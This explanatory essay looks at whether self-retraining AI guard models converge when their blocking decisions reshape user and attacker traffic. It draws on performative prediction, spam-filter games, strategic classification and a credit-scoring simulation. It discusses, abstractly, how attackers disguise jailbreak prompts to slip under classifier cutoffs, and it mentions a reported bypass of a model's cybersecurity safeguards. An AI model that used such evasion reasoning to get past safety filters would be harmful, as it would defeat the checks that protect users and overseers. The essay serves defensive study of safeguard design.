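# Do self-updating safety filters converge when their decisions reshape the traffic they learn from?

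## How a safety filter comes to shape its own training data

A guard model, or safety filter, is a separate classifier that decides whether to block a prompt to the main AI model or the model's answer. Companies add one to a chatbot or coding assistant because training the main model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason: changing the main model is expensive, while a guard model can be small (0.6 to 9 billion parameters) and run beside a much larger model at little extra cost. A company can also retrain the guard model separately.

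Each new version of the filter is trained on data gathered while the previous version was in use, so the filter's own decisions affect what it learns from. The data includes prompts that people reworded after a block and prompts from attackers who had worked out what gets through, but it lacks the prompts of people who gave up. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the thing it was meant to predict, and they develop a theory of what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained under these conditions. Retraining may eventually produce a filter that no longer changes, but the filter may also drift indefinitely or alternate between two versions, each a reasonable response to the traffic the other caused.

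### What the filter does

In its simplest form, a guard model is a switch between answering and refusing. In the formula given in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), the user receives the main model's answer, f(x), if the guard classifies the prompt x as safe, and a fixed refusal otherwise. Some systems redirect blocked requests instead of refusing them. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests for its model Fable 5 to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

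The check can come before or after the main model runs. Checking only the prompt saves computation, but *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a classifier that lets a prompt through when given the prompt alone and flags it when also given the answer. Many systems check at both points. OpenAI, for instance, checks the text and images that go into its image generator and then the finished picture. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) saves computation by using a light first stage to score the traffic and send about 5.5% of it to a stronger second classifier. The system as a whole refuses 0.05% of production queries.

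Any such filter will miss some unsafe prompts and block some harmless ones, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A filter that relies on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) observes, but it will also block people who use the same words for innocent reasons. Developers can partly choose how much to block. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous.

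### One turn of the loop

In June 2026 Anthropic had to quickly change what its cybersecurity safeguards blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting the model past those safeguards. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. That August, Anthropic loosened the same model's biology classifier, which was so broad at launch that it blocked almost all biology queries. The company rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology requests were switched to a weaker model about 85% less often than before.

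Each new version of the filter changes what people type next. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5. This is fair to a programmer with an innocent debugging question, but it also helps an adaptive attacker, someone who changes prompts in response to what the current filter blocks. The programmer may rephrase the question, leave out the alarming word, or take the question to another product. The attacker may do the same things more persistently. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that attackers and defenders will keep adapting to each other, and that the safeguards may become more or less effective as they do.

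The operator then has to determine which of the logged prompts were harmful, a step prone to error. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in use at Anthropic. After each response, the system appends a short instruction for the model to assess whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should look at it, and whether the model refused. On Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also turned up large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and helped the company improve its other classifiers. The earlier labels were therefore incomplete, and a classifier trained on such labels learns to miss the same kinds of misuse.

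The last step is retraining, where the theory assumes that the operator refits the filter directly to the new traffic. In practice the process is often less direct. The training data for the biology update, for example, came from a set of written rules. Traffic still influences retraining, because it largely determines which failures people notice and decide to fix. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers may change in response to feedback and to lessons from their behavior in the real world, which is enough to create a feedback loop between the filter and its traffic.

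### Stable filters and optimal filters

Perdomo and colleagues represent everything that happens between deployment and the next training set as a distribution map, a rule that gives the traffic that appears when a given filter is in service. Write θ for the filter's settings, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the traffic that follows from deploying it. D(θ) includes the effects of rewording, giving up and deliberate evasion, without separating them by motive. Strategic classification, a special case, studies classifiers whose subjects change their features, spending effort or money to do so, to get a better decision.

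Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) stress in *Performative Prediction* that the map covers only the changes that deployment causes. It leaves out outside shifts, such as a jailbreak technique that someone publishes for unrelated reasons. In the basic map, the same filter also always brings the same traffic, whenever the operator deploys it. This is doubtful for jailbreaks, because an attacker who learned a disguise under last month's filter will still know it if that filter comes back.

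To compare filters one needs a loss, a penalty for each mistake on a labeled prompt. Let Risk(θ, D) stand for the average loss of filter θ on traffic D. The performative risk of a filter is then its average loss on the traffic that it causes itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A filter is performatively optimal if no other filter has a lower performative risk. In symbols, the optimal filter θ_O satisfies

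θ_O = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

where "argmin" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. Retraining solves a different problem. It takes the traffic that the current filter θ_t has caused, treats it as fixed, and looks for the best fit:

θ_(t+1) = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_t))

A filter is performatively stable if this procedure hands the same filter back, which is to say that it is the best fit to the traffic it causes:

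θ_S = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

The definitions of θ_O and θ_S differ only in the second slot, which determines the traffic used to judge each candidate filter. For optimality, each candidate is judged on the traffic it would itself cause, while for stability, every candidate is judged on the traffic of the filter already in place. An operator can therefore check stability from its own logs by retraining and seeing whether the filter changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to establish, because it depends on how people would have behaved under filters that nobody has deployed.

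A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the two notions can differ. Each coin carries a visible mark X, which is either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The predicted chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. Here μ is the coin's bias independent of the prediction, and ε is the sensitivity, which is how much the chance of heads shifts per unit change in θ.

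Retraining measures the coin's current bias, μ + εθ, and makes it the new θ. The predictor stops changing when θ = μ + εθ, so the stable point is μ/(1−ε). Finding the optimum requires accounting for how the coin's bias changes with θ. The average squared error is then ¼ − 2μθ + (1−2ε)θ², which is smallest at μ/(1−2ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable point is 0.25 and the optimum is about 0.33. At the stable point, the predictor gives a coin marked +1 a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. At the optimum, the predictor gives it an 83% chance, but it lands heads only 77% of the time. The optimum still has a lower average loss (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to guess. An engineer who started from the optimum and retrained to correct the discrepancy would move to 0.267, then 0.253, and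 on toward 0.25, slightly raising the average loss with each correction even though each one fits the data in hand.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the data one has, from steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. A guard model could in principle steer by blocking a mostly harmless style of prompt, so that attackers would have to use a style that is easier to recognize. Plain retraining does not optimize for this effect on attackers, because it only fits the model to existing data.

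### Settling, drifting and alternating

The coin's retraining rule, next θ = μ + ε × current θ, is an instance of a loop that can be written with one number:

next = a + b × current

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes retraining in this form. The constant a comes from the part of the data that does not depend on the model, and b is the feedback strength, the share of the current value that carries over into the next. If b is not 1, the loop leaves exactly one value unchanged, a/(1−b), and each round multiplies the distance from that value by b.

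Suppose the number is the percentage of borderline prompts that a guard model blocks, and that the first version blocks 10%.

| b | a | Percentage blocked by successive versions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 30 | 10, 25, 17.5, 21.25 … | settles at 20, overshooting on the way |
| 1 | 2 | 10, 12, 14, 16 … | drifts |
| −1 | 40 | 10, 30, 10, 30 … | alternates |

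The loop settles when b is strictly between −1 and 1. At b = 1 the filter moves by the same amount every round, unless a is zero, in which case it stays where it started. At b = −1 the stable value is 20, but each retraining overshoots it and lands equally far away on the other side. Outside this range, the distance from the stable value grows each round. A real percentage cannot leave the range from 0 to 100, so a drifting filter would eventually block all borderline prompts or none of them. When θ is a list of parameters rather than a single number, the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for settling.

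The sign of b depends on how the filter affects people's behavior and the labels. It could be positive if reviewers tend to treat a block as evidence that the prompt was harmful, because a stricter filter would then lead to more prompts being labeled harmful, and training on those labels would make the next version stricter still. With adaptive attackers, b seems more likely to be negative. A stricter filter pushes them to disguise their prompts better, which moves those prompts out of the borderline region. The prompts that remain there are mostly innocent, so the next version is more lenient and the attackers come back.

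Hardt shows that under this model, three successive versions are enough to measure b, since b is the second change divided by the first. In the second row of the table, the changes are +15 and −7.5, so b is −0.5. The estimate fails if the environment changes between versions for reasons unrelated to the filter, as presumably often happens with jailbreaks.

Convergence doesn't show that the filter is good, because a retraining loop can settle on a bad model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed an example that settles on the worst model available. In a version with illustrative numbers, the model is a single number θ, deploying it puts all the data at z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. For any fixed z the best fit is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and the loop settles at 0. But when each θ is evaluated on the data it causes,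 its loss is ½θ² − 0.75θ², or −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Retraining therefore raises the loss in every round, even though it converges. The loss function is artificial, and a guard model need not behave this badly.

In a more ordinary failure, the filter stops changing but still misses most harmful prompts. Suppose attackers send 1,000 harmful prompts a day. The filter blocks the plain wording, so the senders of 900 of them switch to a disguise that this classifier cannot tell apart from 50,000 ordinary prompts. Suppose also that the loss counts one missed harmful prompt as heavily as 50 wrongful blocks. Blocking the disguise would prevent 900 misses, which count as much as 45,000 wrongful blocks, but it would cause 50,000 wrongful blocks, so the best fit lets the disguised prompts through. Retraining returns the same filter every time, and nine-tenths of the harmful prompts get through.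 The filter may even be performatively optimal, if no other setting of the same classifier would do better. If reviewers also mistake the 900 disguised prompts for harmless ones and log them that way, the measured loss will be lower than the true loss.

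## Spam filters and the senders who rewrite around them

Email providers faced adaptive attackers long before anyone wrote a jailbreak. Simple spam filters worked well until senders began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Each time the filter makers learned to catch a trick, the senders found another. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game in which every change to a message counts against the spammer. Later researchers changed the order of moves so that the filter's designer plans for the spammer's response before seeing it. An operator who only retrains on logged traffic always responds after spammers have changed their messages, and can end up with a worse filter than one chosen in advance.

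### A spammer with a budget

The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' study is a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a weight, which is high if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. The designer moves first and trains the filter on mail that nobody has tampered with, so the game leaves out poisoning, where attackers plant messages in the training data. The spammer knows the weights and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a message under the threshold. Changes have a cost because an advertisement edited too heavily no longer sells anything. If they cost more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the original. Legitimate senders don't change their messages. The designer then builds a new filter against the spammer's strategy.

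The new filter has to estimate how likely a spammer is to send a given message x′, including the cases where x′ started out as something else. If A(x) is the message that the spammer sends in place of x, then

P(x′ after rewriting | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x with A(x) = x′

A message that scores just below the old threshold and is full of innocent words is now suspicious, because a spammer who disguised spam with the least effort would produce a message like that.

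Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter designed to anticipate spammers' rewriting on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. Their simulated spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for each delivered message, so it could add up to 20 words. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any rewriting and all 481 afterwards. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164. These are best-case figures, because the new filter used the spammer's exact scoring rules and method, which a real designer would have to guess.

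The ordinary filter had also blocked two legitimate messages. The new one could let such messages through because spammers now rarely sent spam without disguising it, so a message that looked like plain spam was more likely to be legitimate. This inference is correct only as long as spammers keep disguising their messages. If they went back to plain spam, more of it would get through.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average performance alternated between two values. Once the innocent words that the spammer added had appeared in a lot of spam, the next filter no longer treated them as innocent, so the spammer dropped them. The filter after that then treated them as innocent again. The one-number retraining loop behaves the same way when its feedback strength b is −1. The spammer was a program that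 modeled every new filter as naive Bayes, but the messages were real.

### Choosing a filter with the response in mind

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the filter's designer the leader. The designer works out how senders would respond to each possible filter, then picks the one that does best once they have responded.

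They argued against two established alternatives. The first is to prepare for the worst case, in which the spammer wants to do the filter as much damage as possible. But a spammer wants to make money and will not spend it on damage that brings none. The second is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. This suits a game in which both sides move at once, but it protects the designer only if the equilibrium is unique, the spammer also plays it, and the spammer has no information about the filter. Spammers and people who write jailbreaks can both get such information by trying messages on the filter.

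In this model, rewriting a message costs the sender half the squared distance between its old and new features, multiplied by a constant, so small edits are cheap and large ones quickly become expensive. The sender's best response then has a simple form:

new features = old features + τ × w

Here w is the filter's list of weights, and τ is a negative number that depends on how much the sender cares about delivery and how hard rewriting is. The sender changes the message in the direction that lowers its spam score fastest, which reduces the score by |τ| times the squared length of w. For a given τ, rewriting therefore lowers the score more when the filter's weights are large, and the designer must account for this when choosing them.

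Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, honest and dishonest, as a single player who wants mail delivered. Even so, legitimate messages hardly change. With the smallest penalty on rewriting that the researchers tried, their model added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 to the average legitimate message and deleted 1.6.

They compared seven kinds of filter on four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails, training each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and testing it on later mail in chronological order. Counting only statistically significant differences, the best Stackelberg filter beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier, 69 times and lost 6 times. It beat ordinary logistic regression by 57 to 5 and a worst-case version of the same game by 48 to 9. Against a filter based on Nash equilibrium, the count was almost even, at 16 to 14.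 The Stackelberg filter also gained little on the one collection that covered only a few months, which the researchers attributed to the mail having barely changed. The senders of these emails had never encountered the filters under test, so the experiment measures how well the filters work on later mail, but not how well they would work against spammers who were responding to them.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the problem a more general form and the name that researchers now use. Their leader, the Jury, publishes a classifier f. Their follower, the Contestant, starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant changes features only when this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to judge people by what they were before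 they changed anything, and so maximizes

probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

where h(x) is the correct label for the original features and Δ(x) is what the Contestant submits. Publishing the classifier may look reckless, but Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a secret classifier can leak, and that outsiders can often work out its rules from its decisions. A guard model's block notices make this easier.

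Their main positive result concerns costs that they call separable:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

The cost of a change has one term for the starting point and another for the destination. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that uses the number of books in an applicant's home to predict success, which encourages parents to buy books that nobody will read. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. Suppose the students who deserve a place are those with more than 100 books at home, and any family would pay for at most 40 more to get in. If the school sets its bar at 140, it admits the right students, because families who start above 100 will buy enough books to reach the bar and the others will find it too expensive.

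Hardt and colleagues prove that this works in general for separable costs. A rejected person always takes the lowest-cost route to acceptance, so the Jury can do as well with a single cutoff on c₂ as with any other rule. Their algorithm finds the cutoff that best separates the labeled examples before any gaming, then makes it stricter by 2, the highest cost anyone would accept. With enough examples, its accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best possible. Without such structure in the costs, the problem is computationally intractable in general, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum is hard.

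They also tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set by hand the cost to a spammer of changing each of 15 features. Removing a web address or phone number had a high cost, because spam without one loses much of its purpose, and changing the number of words had a low one. The simulated spammers then responded according to different costs from those the algorithm had used. The algorithm still beat a support vector machine, even when there was only a little gaming. This is good evidence that the method tolerates wrong guesses about costs, but weaker evidence about how it would perform against real spammers, since the simulated ones always found their best response.

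### The cutoff that retraining abandons

Perdomo and colleagues observe that the leader's best choice in such a game is the performatively optimal filter, because the leader judges each candidate on the traffic it would cause. An operator who retrains moves after the attackers. If retraining converges, it reaches a performatively stable filter, which may not be the one a leader would choose. When both sides update constantly, it is also less clear who the leader is.

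The numbers in this example are invented. A guard model gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and blocks every prompt at or above a cutoff. Before anyone rewrites, the scores of harmless prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and those of harmful prompts from 0.5 to 1. An attacker can lower a prompt's score by at most 0.2, because disguising it further would spoil the request, and aims for 0.05 below the cutoff to be safe. Harmless users do not rewrite. The penalty is 5 for missing all the harmful prompts and 1 for blocking all the harmless ones, with proportionally smaller penalties for partial failures.

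A cutoff of 0.50 makes no errors on the original traffic. Once the operator deploys it, attackers rewrite their prompts to score 0.45, which they can do from any score up to 0.65. 30% of the harmful prompts get through this way, so the loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The operator labels all of these prompts correctly and retrains. Because they all score 0.45, a cutoff of 0.45 would catch them while blocking only 10% of the harmless prompts. Its loss would be 0.1 on the logged traffic, but once it is deployed, attackers aim for 0.40 and the loss rises to 1.1.

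| Cutoff | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Loss | Cutoff after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.50 |

Evasion stops working at a cutoff of 0.35. An attacker would have to lower a prompt's score to 0.30, which is possible only from 0.50 or below, and practically no harmful prompt starts that low. A cutoff of 0.35 also has the lowest loss. Between 0.35 and 0.50, the loss at cutoff c is 8c − 2.5, so lowering the cutoff reduces the loss. Below 0.35, there is no evasion left to prevent, and a lower cutoff only blocks more harmless prompts. A cutoff above 0.50 misses even more harmful prompts than 0.50 does.

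Retraining abandons the 0.35 cutoff at once. Attackers gain nothing from disguising their prompts at this cutoff, so all the harmful prompts in the new log score above 0.50. The filter has blocked the 30% of harmless prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.50. Judged on this log, the filter is far too strict, and a cutoff of 0.50 would make no mistakes. The operator restores 0.50, the attackers disguise their prompts again, and the loss returns to 1.5. The average loss over a full cycle is 0.9, three times the loss from staying at 0.35.

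No cutoff in this example is stable. The labels are correct and each retraining finds the best fit, so better labeling or a better optimizer would not help. The operator lacks information about what the attackers would do under a looser filter. The log from 0.35 contains none, but older logs contain some. If the operator pooled the traffic of all four versions in equal parts, 0.35 would narrowly be the best fit, with a loss of 0.30 against 0.325 for 0.40. After two more rounds at 0.35, the old disguises would make up a small enough part of the pool for 0.40 to fit better, and the filter would begin to loosen.

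The result also depends on harmless users not adapting to the filter. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, everyone responds to the classifier. If harmless users could also lower their scores by 0.2, all those between 0.35 and 0.50 could reach 0.30, and practically none of the attackers could. The cutoff of 0.35 would then make no mistakes, like the school's bar of 140 books, and retraining would leave it in place.

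*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that stable points of this kind cease to exist if any randomly chosen fraction of the population does not respond. In the illustration, a few harmless users who never reword their prompts would be enough to remove the stable point. Their prompts would keep scoring between 0.35 and 0.50, with no harmful prompts near them, so retraining would raise the cutoff to let them through.

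Jagadeesan and colleagues also doubt that people respond as precisely as the theory assumes. If everyone knew the cutoff and responded perfectly, people would either move exactly to the boundary or not move at all, leaving a pile of cases on the accepted side and a gap on the rejected side. American credit scores from 2003 show no such break at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, and Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant break where the site rounds up to the next half star. The number of students did jump at the pass mark in New York's high school exit exams, but because teachers raised students' scores past it while grading. The jump disappeared after the state reformed its grading.

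Their alternative assumes that each person aims at a slightly wrong cutoff. The traffic then changes gradually as the cutoff moves, stable points exist again, and the best cutoff is less strict. The right assumption for jailbreakers probably depends on the attacker. Someone who tries a few rewordings by hand is like the loan applicants, who have only a rough idea of where the cutoff is. An attacker whose program can test thousands of variants against the filter has something closer to the teachers' control.

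### What harmless users pay

At the best cutoff in the illustration, the filter blocks 30% of harmless prompts, compared with none at 0.50. This cutoff is still the best because the loss function counts missing all harmful prompts as five times worse than blocking all harmless ones. People who send harmless prompts might weigh the two errors differently.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define social burden as the least effort a person who ought to be accepted would need to get through, averaged over all such people. Those who already pass count as zero. For a guard model, the people who ought to be accepted are harmless users, and the effort is rewording a prompt until the filter allows it.

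This burden can grow faster than the share of users blocked. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the effort equals the drop in score needed to reach the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.45, a tenth of harmless users need an average drop of 0.025, so the burden is 0.0025. At 0.35, three tenths of them need an average drop of 0.075, so the burden is 0.0225. The share of users affected has tripled, but the burden is nine times as large, because the newly blocked users add to it and those already blocked must lower their scores further.

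Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off between accuracy and the burden on deserving people is unavoidable under fairly general assumptions about costs. Compared with the cutoff that would be most accurate if nobody gamed the classifier, any cutoff that does better against gaming also imposes a higher burden. As the cutoff gets stricter, accuracy against gaming rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. The Stackelberg solution is the cutoff at that peak, so it is harder on deserving people than any other cutoff worth considering.

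An operator can also choose an intermediate cutoff. Milli and colleagues suggest starting near the ordinary cutoff and tightening gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a new classifier. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that, across a broad class of assumptions about how people respond, assuming perfect responses leads to the optimal cutoff with the highest burden. If real attackers are clumsy, a designer who plans for flawless ones burdens harmless users to prevent attacks that would have failed anyway.

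The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When they simulated stricter lending cutoffs, the gap in burden between the two groups widened at every level of difficulty they tried for raising a score. They prove that such a gap grows with strictness if the classifier rates one group's honest members as more suspicious, and also if one group finds it harder to change its features. Both conditions could apply to users of a guard model, since a security researcher's ordinary questions resemble an attacker's, and someone writing in a second language may struggle to find a wording that passes.

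## A simulated credit scorer that is retrained until it settles

The cutoff in the last illustration never settled, although the labels were correct and each retraining found the best fit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to changes in the filter. How weak the response must be depends on the shape of the loss. They also simulated a lender that keeps retraining its credit scorer while applicants adjust their applications. There, retraining settled under much stronger responses than the theorem allows.

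### What the theorem assumes

Sensitivity, ε, is how far the traffic moves per unit of change in the filter. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of traffic by the earth mover's distance. If two sets of traffic are two piles of earth, this is the least work that would reshape one pile into the other, counting work as the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Suppose, as an illustration, that the senders of 10% of prompts each lower their prompt's score by 0.2 and nobody else changes anything. The traffic has then moved by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of filters θ and θ′,

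distance from D(θ) to D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance from θ to θ′

The distance between two filters is the straight-line distance between their lists of settings. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of a government that subsidizes everyone below a cutoff on a poverty score. In that example, ε is proportional to the share of people affected when the cutoff moves by one unit.

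Smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Training follows this slope when it adjusts the filter, so with a small β, a slightly reworded prompt pulls the filter in almost the same direction as the original.

Strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves. Plotted against the filter's settings, a strongly convex loss is a bowl with a single lowest point, and its slope rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from that point. The flatter the bowl, the further a small change in the traffic can move its lowest point.

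The theorem combines the three into one number:

ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable filter, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less.

### Why each retraining closes the gap

If any two filters, θ and θ′, are a distance d apart, then by the definition of sensitivity their traffic is at most εd apart. Retraining on the traffic of θ produces a new filter, G(θ).

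Now evaluate G(θ′) on the traffic of θ. On the traffic of θ′, which it was fitted to, G(θ′) lies at the bottom of the bowl, where the slope is zero. Changing the traffic by at most εd changes that slope by at most βεd. The slope also rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from the bottom of the new bowl, and the bottom of the new bowl is G(θ). So G(θ′) can be at most βεd/γ away from G(θ):

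distance from G(θ) to G(θ′) ≤ ρ × distance from θ to θ′

Under this condition, at most one filter can be stable, because retraining must bring any two filters closer together but would leave two stable filters the same distance apart. A stable filter must also exist. Each change from one version to the next is at most ρ times the previous change, so the changes add up to a finite distance and the versions converge to one filter. After t retrainings, the distance to that filter is at most ρ to the power t times the starting distance.

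The coin-tossing example fits this exactly. Its β and γ are equal, so ρ equals ε, or 0.2, and each correction removed four-fifths of the remaining gap to 0.25. Convergence is much slower when ρ is close to 1. Shrinking the gap to 1% of its starting size takes at most 7 retrainings at ρ = 0.5, but up to 44 at ρ = 0.9 and 459 at ρ = 0.99. At one retraining a month, 459 would take 38 years, and outside shifts would have moved the stable point many times by then.

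In a one-number loop, ρ is an upper limit on the size of the feedback strength b. It doesn't determine the sign of b, so a filter with ρ below 1 may approach its stable point from one side or overshoot it on the way.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem needs all its conditions. Retraining can fail once ρ reaches 1, and without strong convexity it can fail however weak the response is. In their example without strong convexity, the loss is βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. The filter jumps between the two ends forever, even if ε is one millionth, because a linear loss is always lowest at one end of the range.

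### How far the stable filter is from the best one

Under similar assumptions, a stable filter also cannot be too far from a performatively optimal one:

distance from θ_S to θ_O ≤ 2L_zε/γ

L_z is the most that a fixed filter's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and β limits how much the loss's slope can change.

Suppose the optimum is a distance d from the stable filter. Moving to the optimum raises the loss on the stable filter's own traffic by at least (γ/2)d², because the stable filter minimizes that loss. The move also changes the traffic, which can lower the loss by at most L_zεd. The optimum's overall loss cannot be higher than the stable filter's, so the reduction must be at least as large as the increase, which gives the bound d ≤ 2L_zε/γ. If people hardly respond to the filter, ε is small, and an operator who simply retrains ends up close to the filter that a Stackelberg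 leader would have chosen.

For larger ε the bound can be too loose to help. In the example where retraining settles on the worst available model, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so ρ is 0.75 and the theorem applies. If θ may range from −1 to 1, L_z is 1 and the bound is 1.5. The stable point is at 0, so every model in the range is within 1 of it, and the bound rules none of them out.

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic find the same behavior in the coin example when the coin has no built-in bias. If ε is between ½ and 1, retraining converges to a prediction of 50% for every coin, which has the highest average loss of any prediction.

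### The lender and its applicants

Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using data on 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. About 45% of them had defaulted. The lender uses logistic regression to predict default from ten features. This method adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Applicants can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. Changing these features does not affect whether an applicant will default.

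Applicants want a low predicted risk, but changing features costs them the squared distance moved, divided by 2ε. Their best response is

new features = old features − ε × θ

for the three features that they can change. Brückner and Scheffer's email senders follow the same rule in different notation. A larger ε makes changes cheaper, and the sensitivity of the distribution map is at most this same ε. Applicants start from their original features in every round, so they carry no tricks over from one scorer to the next.

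The strong convexity comes from regularization, a penalty on large weights that the lender adds to the loss. The penalty is γ/2 times the squared length of θ, with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β is at least 2, the theorem applies only if ε is below about 0.027.

Perdomo and colleagues tried ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Only 0.01 met the condition, but retraining also settled within a few rounds at ε = 1. It diverged when ε was too large, as at 1,000. In a version with only two features, both changeable, retraining settled close to the optimum at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100.

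At ε = 1, ρ is at least 37, so the condition is very conservative here, partly because the theorem has to cover the worst case for all of its quantities at once. For instance, its γ includes only the curvature from the penalty, although the logistic loss adds some when averaged over a varied group of applicants. An operator who calculated a ρ of 5 for a real filter would learn very little about whether retraining would settle.

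The applicants' response is also unusually easy for the scorer to handle. All applicants shift by the same amount in the same direction, whether or not they will default, so the differences between them stay the same. A scorer with an unpenalized constant term could cancel the shift completely by adjusting that constant. This can't work for jailbreaks, because the people who change their prompts the most are the ones the filter is trying to catch, and they make their prompts more like harmless ones.

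The simulation treats its 18,357 people as the whole population, but an operator sees only a sample of the traffic that a filter could cause. For this case, Perdomo and colleagues require ρ below ½, and they prove only that the filter gets within a chosen distance of the stable point and stays there. The sample size in their proof grows as 1/(ε × chosen distance) to the power m, where m is the number of dimensions in the data. If ε × chosen distance is 0.1, data with ten dimensions requires a sample on the order of ten billion, and text has far more dimensions. Retraining may need less data than the proof requires, but the proof offers no usable guarantee for a guard model.

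### Lowering ρ with a penalty

The operator has little control over ε, but can raise γ by strengthening the penalty. Adding α/2 times the squared distance from some reference filter θ₀ raises γ by α and leaves the loss's response to the data unchanged, so

ρ = εβ/(γ + α)

A large enough α brings ρ below 1 for any ε. When α is extremely large, retraining settles because the filter stays close to θ₀ regardless of the traffic.

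The credit simulation can illustrate the drawback of a stronger penalty. At ε = 1, the theorem's condition would require a penalty strength γ above 2, about 37 times the value that Perdomo and colleagues used. A scorer with all its weights at zero has an average loss of 0.69, so the penalty on the best fit can't exceed that. This limits the length of θ to 5.0 under the original penalty and 0.83 under the stronger one. For an applicant whose features lie one unit from zero in the most suspicious direction, the original scorer could predict a default risk of up to 99%, while the heavily penalized one could go no higher than 70%, leaving any constant term aside. A guard model under a similar limit would struggle to block anything with confidence. If the penalty tied it to an older version, it would also be slower to learn to recognize a new jailbreak.

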